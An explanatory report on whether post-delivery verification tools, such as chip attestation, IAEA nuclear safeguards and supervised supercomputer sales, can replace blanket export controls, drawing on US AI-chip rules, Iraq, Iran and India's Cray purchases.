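# Technical tools against unauthorised use of controlled technology, and whether they can replace blanket export controls

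## What export controls do and what a technical alternative has to do

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. They cover weapons and items with both civilian and military uses ("dual-use" items), such as machine tools, nuclear equipment, supercomputers and the chips that train artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A government that fears misuse can impose a blanket export control, which refuses or restricts sales to a whole country or class of buyers, whatever the individual buyer intends. The alternative is conditional supply, in which the government allows a sale only if someone can check or limit the item's location, user or use afterwards. Conditional supply needs tools that work after delivery, such as seals, cameras, location checks and software locks, and the case for it depends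 on how well those tools work against a buyer who wants to cheat.

### How a licence works

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian goods with military uses. An exporter begins with the control list, which describes items in technical terms and gives each a code. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, and computers containing them have 4A090. The code and the destination usually determine whether the exporter needs a licence.

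Separate rules on end users and end uses can require a licence even for an item that is not on the control list, or that could otherwise be exported to its destination without one, as *Export Due Diligence Measures Highlighted in BIS Guidance* explains. AI chips come under a rule of this kind. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that an exporter needs a licence to supply them to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the company operates somewhere else. That requirement dates from November 2023.

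BIS then reviews the application under a stated policy, such as a "presumption of denial", which means the exporter should expect a refusal, or case-by-case review, in which officials weigh the particular deal. In January 2026 BIS moved one class of AI chips for China from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with conditions. Its notice in the Federal Register capped shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers in the United States, and required the buyer to screen out unauthorised remote users. The policy therefore relies partly on buyers to check their own customers.

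The buyer may also have to sign an end-use statement. On BIS's *Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser*, it ticks a box to certify what it will do with the goods, for instance use them itself as manufacturing equipment. For countries other than China, the US federal regulation of the same name automatically requires the statement only for certain major military equipment, though BIS may ask for it case by case. A signed statement also proves little, since BIS warns that the details preprinted on a company's letterhead are not evidence of who signed, where the goods are going or what they are for.

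US rules still apply after the goods leave the United States. A foreign owner who ships a controlled item to a third country (a re-export), or hands it to someone else in the same country, may need a licence just as the original exporter did.

Suppose an American firm makes an AI server, a computer built around several Nvidia chips, and sells it to a distributor. The distributor sells it to a reseller, who sells it to a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, that rents out computing power over the internet. If the reseller instead ships the server to China, that is diversion, which means moving a legally sold item to a place, user or use that its licence does not allow.

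The American firm is probably not liable. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that chip designers and server builders are liable for what happens after a resale only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the goods. Under the regulations, as quoted by the law firm MassPoint PLLC, knowledge also includes awareness of a high probability, which may be inferred from a person's "willful avoidance of facts". In its "Know Your Customer" guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, BIS therefore tells sellers to look for red flags, such as an order that makes no sense for the buyer's business. A seller who sees a red flag has to ask questions and may not deliberately avoid learning the answers. If there are no red flags, the seller can rely on what the customer says.

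The reseller that diverts the server is liable, wherever the reseller is. BIS can impose a civil penalty on its own authority, but a criminal case requires an indictment and then extradition. Building the case may also require company records held abroad, and Avellar and Grunewald note that obtaining them may be impractical unless the foreign government cooperates.

### Why governments restrict whole countries

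Once the server reaches Johor, officials in Washington have no routine way to see what happens to it. They can send an inspector, but visits take a lot of staff time, and Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as having a relatively small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has asked Congress to give BIS $450 million for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would still leave a gap. They propose that private auditors do some of the checking, though BIS has no system for accrediting them.

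The importing country's government may also lack information about who buys the chips. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that his officials were struggling to enforce the latest American rules because they lacked proper records of the country's chip customers, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). Weeks earlier, he had said that Malaysia was considering its own law to monitor data centre operations and chip use, according to Reuters's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

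Dual use makes the problem harder, because the same server in Johor can train a model that reads X-rays or one that helps design weapons. An official who can't tell the buyers apart after delivery has to decide before delivery, using the information available then, and the buyer's country is the easiest thing to check.

BIS took this approach in November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. A licence requirement is milder than a ban because BIS can approve applications, but it applies equally to an honest Malaysian-owned data centre and a front company.

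### What blanket controls cost

Sellers lose business under export controls. The American chip industry's association, SIA (2025), criticised an earlier and much wider scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, for imposing worldwide licensing and country quotas on mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size". SIA speaks for companies that wanted to sell more chips, but its criticism that the rule ignored use fairly describes blanket controls in general. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

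Export controls also harm legitimate users. Malaysia has attracted nearly 100 billion US dollars of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Bankers told Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, that about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centres there had stopped. That was on 13 November, three days before BIS made the new rule public, so a smuggling investigation and the expectation of controls were enough to stop them. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, points out that the projects at risk include those counting on demand from Chinese firms, which BIS wants to cut off, so not all of the harm falls on bystanders.

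Buyers who cannot rely on a supplier also look for another one. The Chinese government has used earlier American controls to justify heavy investment in domestic chip firms such as Biren and Moore Threads, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that Chinese laboratories have learned to get more out of less hardware. China would probably have wanted its own chips anyway, so it is hard to say how much of this the controls caused. Some buyers whom the controls shut out turn to smugglers.

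*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, links these costs to the breadth of the controls. Controls have to be broad to work, but that breadth harms American firms and alienates partner countries. CNAS proposed building checks into the chips themselves so that governments could target particular users and uses. CSIS doubts that this would solve the problem, because a chip that reports to the United States may also drive customers to other suppliers. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that any existed.

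### Detection and prevention; location, user and use

A detection tool reveals unauthorised use, while a prevention tool stops it by disabling the item or blocking the operation. If the Johor server is in the wrong country, a detection tool only produces a report. An official must then read the report, believe it and have some power over the people responsible before anything more happens. A prevention tool works without the official, but its mistakes are worse because a misfire switches off a paying customer's computer, whereas a false alarm from a detection tool leads to an unnecessary investigation.

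Tools also differ in what they check. For the Johor server there are three separate things to find out.

| | What someone has to find out | A breach | A typical check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Is the server still in the Johor building? | The reseller ships it to China | Inspection, or timing the chip's signals |
| User | Who owns it, and who rents it? | A restricted company rents it through a front | Tracing the customer's ownership |
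| Use | What is it computing? | The customer designs weapons with it | Comparing the customer's stated purpose with its business and its computing records |

A pass on one row is weak evidence of a pass on the others. CSIS gives the example of a chip in Singapore, whose location is the same whether its user is an American university or a supplier to China's armed forces. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, on behalf of Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. If the report is right, those chips would have passed any location check.

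Under the November 2026 rule, location, user and use all matter for the same server. Location matters because Malaysia is on the list of five countries. The user matters because exporters now need a licence for any data centre, anywhere, that they know will supply significant computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. (BIS calls this an "end-use control", although it depends mostly on who the customer is.) The use matters because BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products to shoppers. A Chinese retailer may therefore rent the server to rank its products, but needs a licence to train a large model on it. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the duty also covers a data centre that takes on such customers after the sale, even if whoever holds the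 chips had no part in the original purchase. Enforcing this requires a way to learn about customers and workloads years after delivery.

### Attestation

Many of the proposed tools for AI chips rely on attestation, a device's cryptographic proof of its identity and state. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key and keeps a matching public key. A verifier sends the chip a new random number, and the chip combines it with a measurement of the software it is running and signs the result with the secret key. The verifier then tests the signature against the public key. A valid signature means that the response came from that chip, running that software, and because the random number is new, the response cannot be a recording of an old one. This is much stronger evidence than a printed serial number. It does not by itself show where the chip is or who is renting it, and a chip that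 is switched off or disconnected cannot respond. CSIS points out that many data centres sit behind firewalls and that large operators rarely run all their chips at once, so a missing response is weak evidence of smuggling. Attestation also depends on keeping the key secret, and CNAS warned that manufacturers do not typically design commercial versions of these features to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the chip in hand.

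### When a tool that can be beaten is still worth having

A buyer who cares only about money complies when the expected penalty for cheating is larger than the gain:

$$pF > G$$

Here $p$ is the probability of detection, $F$ the penalty and $G$ the gain from cheating.

Suppose a reseller in Malaysia could make an extra 10 million dollars by sending a batch of servers to China, but would lose 50 million dollars in fines and future business if caught. It will comply only if the chance of detection is above 10/50, or 20%. If inspectors alone catch 5% of diversions, the expected penalty is only 2.5 million dollars, so the reseller will send the servers to China.

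Now add a location check so weak that smugglers beat it four times out of five. If it fails independently of the inspectors, the chance of escaping both is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. The chance of detection rises to 24%, the expected penalty to 12 million dollars, and cheating no longer pays. (The independence is generous. Someone who can fool an inspector may well be good at fooling the location check too.)

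A tool can deter smugglers even if they beat it every time, provided that beating it is expensive. Suppose evasion always works but costs 8 million dollars, and the chance of detection is back at 5%. The gain shrinks to 2 million dollars, less than the expected penalty of 2.5 million. Avellar and Grunewald defend imperfect tools on the ground that each one adds cost and friction for the cheat, and that the costs compound when several are used together. Prevention tools also reduce the gain. If there is a chance $q$ that a diverted server will not run, it is worth only $(1-q)G$ to the reseller, and the condition for deterrence becomes $pF > (1-q)G$.

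The formula also shows when detection will not deter. A shell company with a rented office and 1 million dollars in the bank can lose only 1 million dollars, so even certain detection will not outweigh a gain of 10 million. The penalty has to fall on a person or firm with more to lose. A state that wants the servers for a weapons programme may value them far above any resale profit, and then no plausible fine is large enough. It is also hard to estimate $p$. Avellar and Grunewald rate ten ways of checking on AI chips as high, medium or low in effectiveness, but say that the ratings are their own judgement, not test results.

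Governments have tried conditional supply with several technologies, some of them decades older than AI chips, and the record of those attempts is a better guide than invented numbers. Four questions apply to each attempt: what the arrangement checked (location, user or use), who did the checking and whether they had a reason to ignore violations, how it failed or could have failed, and what happened to the broad restriction. A government may lift the restriction, soften it, or keep it and add the tool, so a tool can work exactly as designed without loosening anything.

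## Nuclear supply under international safeguards

The longest record of conditional supply comes from nuclear energy. A country that buys a reactor also needs fuel, equipment and training, and some of the same materials and skills can be used to make a bomb. Since the 1950s, suppliers have sold reactors on condition that the buyer use them peacefully. Most sales now also require the buyer to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is linked to the United Nations. The inspectors' measures are called safeguards.

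One early sale went wrong because it did not provide for inspections. In the 1950s Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it, in return for a promise of peaceful use. India separated plutonium from the reactor's fuel and used it in a nuclear explosion in 1974. The Indian government called the explosion peaceful, and so denied that it had broken its promise.

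Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons accept "comprehensive" safeguards, which cover all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Exporters agree to supply those countries with nuclear material, and with equipment specially designed to process it, only under safeguards. A group of exporters called the Zangger Committee drew up a "trigger list" of items whose export triggers this requirement. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporters formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear explosion, has published wider guidelines since 1978. The IAEA belongs to neither group, according to its safeguards glossary. Governments decide whether to sell and the IAEA checks afterwards, so its inspectors don't risk losing a sale by reporting a violation.

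Some safeguards agreements cover only the item sold, so a buyer can run an unsafeguarded home-built reactor beside a safeguarded imported one. The Nuclear Suppliers Group closed this gap for most buyers in 1992 by making comprehensive safeguards a condition of new sales, though it exempted India in 2008. By 2024 the IAEA was applying safeguards in 190 states, 182 of them with comprehensive agreements. That year it carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

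### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA sets numerical goals for detecting diversion so that inspectors have something to measure. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. It makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, and uranium counts as highly enriched from 20%. The timeliness goal is how soon inspectors should be able to detect that a significant quantity is missing. It depends on the conversion time, an estimate of how long a state with a tested process and a ready workshop would need to turn the material into metal bomb components.

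| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days for metal, 1–3 weeks for pure compounds | One month |
| The same materials inside spent reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

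According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, detection time should roughly match conversion time, although the IAEA may accept a longer detection time in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared material. The match is worst for the most dangerous material, since a state that took plutonium metal could have bomb components in 7–10 days, well within the one-month detection goal. The significant quantities are also high, given that the US Department of Energy has said 4 kg of plutonium could hypothetically be enough for one device. Inspectors could therefore meet their goals and still detect a diversion too late to stop a state from building a bomb.

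The numbers do let inspectors work out how much checking is enough. Suppose a store holds 200 cans, each with 2.5 kg of uranium-235. Anyone who wants 25 kg has to empty ten of them. If inspectors pick $n$ cans at random and measure them, the chance that they miss all ten is roughly

$$\left(1-\frac{n}{200}\right)^{10}$$

A monthly check of 42 cans gives inspectors a better than 90% chance of noticing the loss within a month. Someone could instead take a little from every can, so inspectors also have to measure some cans precisely enough to find a small shortfall.

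### Accounts, seals, cameras and dust

Nuclear material accountancy resembles a financial audit. The operator measures and records everything that enters or leaves a plant, and inspectors compare the records with their own measurements. When the operator takes stock, usually once a year, the inspectors calculate the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

$$\text{MUF} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock}$$

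Fuel arrives at a power reactor in numbered assemblies that inspectors can count, so none should be missing. Accounting is harder at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel to extract plutonium, because every measurement of a liquid or powder has some error. If a large plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an overall error with a standard deviation of 1% is 80 kg. A loss would have to be about 3.3 standard deviations, or 264 kg, for inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting it with a 5% false alarm rate. That is 33 significant quantities of 8 kg each. Better instruments and more frequent stocktaking reduce the figure, but accountancy alone will not detect a loss of 8 kg at a plant of that size.

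Inspectors use seals and cameras to cover the time between measurements. Once they have measured and sealed a container, they need not measure it again while the seal is intact. The traditional IAEA seal is a metal cap that closes over a loop of wire. Staff photograph the random marks inside each cap before use and check them against the photograph when an inspector brings the cap back, to make sure nobody has swapped it. Newer electronic seals pass light through a fibre-optic loop and record the time of any break. Cameras monitor places where material could leave, such as spent-fuel ponds, and Avellar and Grunewald would also use video to inspect data centres. The IAEA's cameras sit in housings that show traces of any attempt to open them. They also sign their images cryptographically, much as a chip signs an attestation, so a substituted recording would fail the signature check.

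In environmental sampling, inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths to collect dust, and laboratories measure the isotopes in single particles. Even a clean enrichment plant releases some particles, and these can show that the operator enriched uranium further than it declared. In early 2023 the IAEA reported finding particles enriched to 83.7% at Iran's Fordow plant, where Iran had declared enrichment to 60%. Iran attributed the particles to unintended fluctuations.

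The IAEA's list of ways to hide a diversion includes false records, dummy fuel assemblies and material borrowed from another site for the day of the inspection. Inspectors combine tools because each one catches only some of these methods. The tools only detect diversion; breaking a seal, for example, does not shut down a reactor. The IAEA expects the risk of early detection to deter governments, but describes that effect as "essentially non-quantifiable".

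### Selling an enrichment plant without its design

Accountancy can track uranium but not knowledge, and this limit matters most for enrichment. Enrichment usually relies on gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate uranium-235 from the slightly heavier uranium-238. Thousands of centrifuges, linked in cascades, can make reactor fuel at 3–5% uranium-235, and the same technology can make weapons material at about 90%.

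IAEA seals and cameras could not have stopped A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, from taking centrifuge technology out of the Netherlands, because he took no nuclear material. From 1972 he worked in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. His employer had him translate technical documents, which gave him access to secret centrifuge designs. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with designs and the names of component suppliers, and Pakistan built its enrichment programme on them. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and Iran based its first centrifuges on it.

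Suppliers can now sell an enrichment plant as a "black box", which the customer operates without access to the design or inner workings of its centrifuges. The supplier builds and installs the centrifuges, and its own staff do any work that would expose the technology. Uranium gas enters through one set of pipes and leaves through others. France and the United States both host plants with Urenco-derived centrifuges on these terms. In its guidelines, the Nuclear Suppliers Group asks exporters to supply enrichment plants, as far as practicable, in a form that the buyer cannot copy.

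A black box prevents copying but does not control what the plant makes. A government that expelled the supplier's engineers and the inspectors would still have working centrifuges, at least until they broke down. The plant therefore also needs safeguards, but the inspectors' need to look inside conflicts with the supplier's need for secrecy. As a compromise, countries with centrifuge technology agreed with the IAEA in the early 1980s to allow a limited number of short-notice visits to the cascade halls, mainly to look for altered pipework. Brazil, which has its own centrifuges, put panels around them and in 2004 negotiated an arrangement for inspectors to check the surrounding pipes and connections.

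It is hard to know how well a black box would resist a determined buyer, because France and the United States already had nuclear weapons and their own enrichment expertise, so neither had much reason to force one open.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq accepted comprehensive safeguards in 1972. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its Tuwaitha research centre, near Baghdad, and checked reactor fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied. The fuel was in place, and the IAEA reported no diversion. During the 1980s, Iraq was secretly developing ways to enrich uranium, chiefly with electromagnetic separators. Some of the work took place at undeclared sites such as Tarmiya, and some at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors did not visit. The IAEA learned the scale of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers.

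After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also started a rushed project to extract highly enriched uranium from the inspected fuel, hoping to finish a weapon between inspections. The Gulf War interrupted the work.

Iraq's agreement covered all nuclear material in the country, declared or not. In practice the IAEA checked what Iraq declared, so the Iraqi government decided where the seals and cameras went. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) treat the period before 1991 as a separate stage in the evolution of the safeguards system. In 1993 the IAEA began a reform, Programme 93+2, to check that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. It introduced some measures, such as environmental sampling, under its existing powers. Others needed new legal authority, which the Additional Protocol of 1997 provided. A state that adopts the protocol reports on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium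 mines, research and equipment exports, and lets inspectors visit more places at short notice.

The IAEA also changed when states must supply design information for new facilities. The old deadline was 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive, by which time a plant could be almost finished. The new rule, known as modified Code 3.1, requires the information as soon as the government decides to build.

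In an early use of sampling by the IAEA, laboratory results in 1992 contradicted North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had separated. North Korea refused the further access that inspectors wanted, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors had detected the discrepancy more than a decade before the test, but other governments failed to make North Korea comply.

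The Additional Protocol is voluntary. Of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements in 2024, 137 also had a protocol in force. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 of those states, but limited its conclusion to declared material in another 61. Most of the 61 are probably hiding nothing, since the IAEA withholds the broader conclusion until it has finished a long evaluation. But the IAEA could have drawn the same limited conclusion about Iraq in early 1990, when Iraq had a secret nuclear weapons programme.

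### Iran since June 2025

Safeguards produced a detailed record of Iran's uranium until the middle of 2025, but they did not stop Iran from enriching it to near weapons grade. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when Israel attacked its nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of this. At 60%, the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

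The IAEA stopped its checks in Iran when the attacks began. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June 2025, and by the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw its inspectors. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Iran and the agency agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran ended that agreement in November. Some inspections resumed, and by late February 2026 inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 facilities that the attacks had not affected, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The remaining one was an unfinished power station with no nuclear material. Iran allowed no access to the bombed sites, where the enriched uranium had been. American and Israeli forces attacked again on 28 February, and the IAEA stopped its work once more.

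The IAEA's newest report, dated 13 November 2026, is confidential, but news agencies have seen it. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that inspectors still cannot verify Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA's guidelines call for a monthly check of such material, but seventeen months have passed without one. The agency inspected the Bushehr nuclear power plant in September, and its director general told governments that this was the only place in Iran inspected in the last quarter, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

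The IAEA is also increasingly concerned about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying modified Code 3.1 and the Additional Protocol, the measures that the IAEA developed after Iraq. The IAEA regards the suspension of modified Code 3.1 as a breach of Iran's obligations.

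Satellite images can still give some warning. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran it had seen regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where highly enriched uranium had been stored. It could not tell from the images what the vehicles were carrying, and asked for access to check the uranium.

Letting inspectors back into Iran would not fully restore the IAEA's knowledge of the country's uranium and centrifuges. Inspectors could weigh the uranium Iran presented and compare it with the 2025 figure, but Iran could plausibly blame any shortfall on the bombing. Centrifuges would be even harder to account for. Since February 2021, Iran has kept inspectors out of the workshops that make and assemble them, and in June 2022 it removed 27 IAEA cameras. The IAEA therefore has no reliable starting inventory of centrifuges, and a few hundred might fit in a building it does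 not know about.

Iran blames the attacks for the standoff. In a statement to other governments, quoted by The Jerusalem Post, it says nobody can guarantee that the United States will not use information from inspections to choose targets. The United States, Britain, France and Germany answer that there is no technical obstacle to inspections and accuse Iran of stonewalling. The IAEA says Iran cannot suspend its safeguards obligations under any circumstances. Iran's fear has some basis, because two members of the IAEA have bombed its nuclear sites, but it would also be a convenient excuse for hiding uranium. Inspectors would have to enter the sites to tell whether the fear is genuine or an excuse.

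### What suppliers still withhold

Safeguards allowed suppliers to sell reactors and fuel to countries they did not fully trust. Iran's Bushehr reactor, for example, was built by Russia and runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%. Suppliers kept much stricter controls on enrichment and reprocessing technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group tells its members to exercise restraint in selling it, and since 2011 has also set conditions for the buyer, such as full compliance with its safeguards agreement. The United States went further in its 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United Arab Emirates, under which the UAE gave up enrichment and reprocessing on its own territory.

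Conversion times help explain the difference. A country with only a power reactor and imported fuel would need months to make bomb components from fresh or spent fuel, and would first have to build or hide a plant to process it. That gives inspectors time to notice and governments time to react. A country with an enrichment or reprocessing plant can build up material only weeks from use in a bomb, so even a perfect inspection may come too late.

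*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar bargain for AI chips, in which only countries that meet international safeguards on AI development could import the most advanced ones. Belfield argues that chips may be easier to control than nuclear goods, because many steps in their supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. However, chips offer much less warning time, because low-enriched uranium needs months of further work before it can be used in a bomb, while an AI chip can be used for a forbidden task the day it is plugged in.

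## Supercomputers sold under supervision in the 1980s and 1990s

The sale of supercomputers under supervision is the closest precedent for selling AI chips with conditions attached. In the 1980s weather services and oil companies used the fastest computers, but the same machines could help design nuclear weapons or break codes. An owner could switch tasks by loading a different program. The United States and Japan, the main makers, therefore sold supercomputers to sensitive buyers under security plans, which limited who could use the machine and required staff to check what it ran.

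The US and Japanese governments agreed in 1984 to control supercomputer exports jointly, because a buyer refused an American machine could otherwise try to buy a Japanese one. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study funded by the US Commerce Department, describes the early arrangement as informal. Officials kept a list of the ten or so fastest computers and agreed the safeguards for each sale with the manufacturer. They did not publish the terms, and American firms came to suspect that their Japanese rivals were given easier ones. In 1991 the governments replaced the list with a performance threshold and gave each other 30 days to review licence applications.

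### What a security plan required

*High-Performance Computing*, by Goodman, Levin and colleagues, calls the prevention tools in a plan "hard" controls and the detection tools "soft" controls. The hard controls required the buyer to keep nationals of restricted countries away from the machine, control the issue of passwords, run only approved applications and keep the computer disconnected from networks and remote terminals. For the soft controls, security staff read the usage logs every day, recorded how each program ran and monitored processor load. A weather model does much the same work at the same hours each day, so an unfamiliar program or a jump in processor time would stand out.

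The strictness of the safeguards depended on the buyer's country. Buyers in Britain and France faced minimal requirements, while those in South Korea and Sweden needed a safeguards plan. Some other buyers also needed a certificate from their own government. Buyers in a country such as Iran would have had to accept every safeguard and could still expect a refusal.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* sets out the buyer's duties under a later standard plan. The buyer's security staff had to inspect programs as necessary, remove any that broke the licence terms and keep logs for at least two years. The buyer could not upgrade the computer without permission and had to admit American inspectors at short notice. Remote "computational access", meaning the ability to create, load or execute a program, also needed permission. A bank customer who sent a transaction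 to an approved program did not count as having this access.

Most of this relied on the buyer to supervise itself. The manufacturer provided a partial check, because its engineers installed and serviced the machine and the buyer had to report any security breach to the manufacturer's representatives immediately.

### The weather computer in New Delhi

India wanted at least two supercomputers to forecast the monsoon. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* (1986), a supercomputer could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful machines took more than 150, by which time over six of the ten days had passed. American officials worried that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier, or that India would use it for weapons. India had set off a nuclear explosion in 1974 and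 remained outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The negotiators reached a tentative agreement on safeguards in December 1986, after a year of talks. The United States had reportedly wanted Americans to operate the computer and make surprise inspections. India objected that this infringed its sovereignty, and the United States reportedly dropped both demands.

India asked for the Cray X-MP/24, which had two processors. In October 1987 the United States approved the single-processor X-MP/14 instead, for about 20 million dollars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The United States thus limited the machine's power as well as supervising its use. In August 1988 the Indian government told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, that it had signed the contract.

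The Cray went to a weather forecasting centre in New Delhi, where it remained under direct American security until 1994, according to Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray*. The one public sign that the restrictions had an effect is a May 1992 Times of India report that the centre had turned away aeronautical engineers who wanted to run "urgent calculations" for a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Cray, the manufacturer, pointed to the incident as proof that safeguards worked, according to Auerbach (1993), in a report reposted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery*. But Cray wanted to sell more computers. The engineers had also asked openly, so the incident is little evidence of how well the safeguards would have worked against a weather scientist who quietly ran missile calculations for a colleague.

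### The second Cray and the Param

Cray also built a machine, No. 1205, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. American officials argued for two years about how to make sure nobody diverted its computing power to nuclear weapons or missiles. India gave up waiting in December 1992, and the $10 million computer stayed in Cray's Wisconsin factory as a test bed for spare parts.

By then India had its own supercomputer. The government had set aside 10 million dollars to develop one, and within three years its engineers had built the Param by linking as many as 256 small processors that anyone could buy. An early model, the Param 8600, combined Intel chips with transputers, British microprocessors designed to be linked together. With 64 processors it had a peak speed of 1.5 billion operations a second. Auerbach reported that the latest Param cost 350,000 dollars and was 28 times as powerful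 as the Cray India had agreed to buy. India could use it in its nuclear programme without anyone's permission, and had already sold Params to universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and to two Russian research institutes.

The factor of 28 probably makes the Param look better than it was. Peak speed is calculated as if every processor were busy all the time, and a programmer has to split a problem well to come close to it. Goodman, Levin and colleagues warned that a parallel computer from Intel was "all but useless" without software that had taken hundreds of person-years to develop. In 1998 the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, still described Indian, Russian and Chinese machines as limited.

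It is also unclear how far export controls led India to build the Param. Goodman and colleagues say that the cost of foreign supercomputers and the constraints on their use drove Indian engineers to build their own. But one Indian team had built a four-processor computer in 1986, before the Cray arrived, and cheap microprocessors were leading engineers everywhere to build similar machines. Gary Milhollin, who ran the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a think tank opposed to the sale, thought the Param vindicated the policy because India had to spend time and money on a less capable machine. That is a fair argument for refusing to sell the most powerful computers, but a weaker one for refusing No. 1205, which used eleven-year-old technology and would have come with logs and inspectors.

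The refusal did not last long either. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Made in America?*, IBM installed a supercomputer at the Bangalore institute's computing centre in 1994 with a Commerce Department licence, and had upgraded it to 5.8 billion operations a second by June 1997.

### Thresholds and country tiers

The 1991 agreement between the United States and Japan defined a supercomputer as any machine that could perform at least 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputer Export Curbs Planned* reported that sales above that level to countries of concern required constant monitoring and inspection of programs. Officials could calculate the rating from a specification sheet because it depended almost entirely on the hardware and took no account of how well the software worked.

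Ordinary computers soon reached the threshold. By 1993 some workstations, the powerful desktop computers that engineers used, counted as supercomputers under the rules. The US government repeatedly raised the limits for sensitive countries. A sale above the limit needed supercomputer safeguards until 1996 and a licence from then on.

| Year of decision | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
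|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |

Goodman and colleagues worked out when a threshold could do any good. Let $L$ be the performance of the best computer that a country of concern could get whatever the rules said, by building it or buying it on the open market. Let $U$ be the least performance that some dangerous application needs. A threshold $T$ can keep that application out of reach only if

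$$L < T \le U$$

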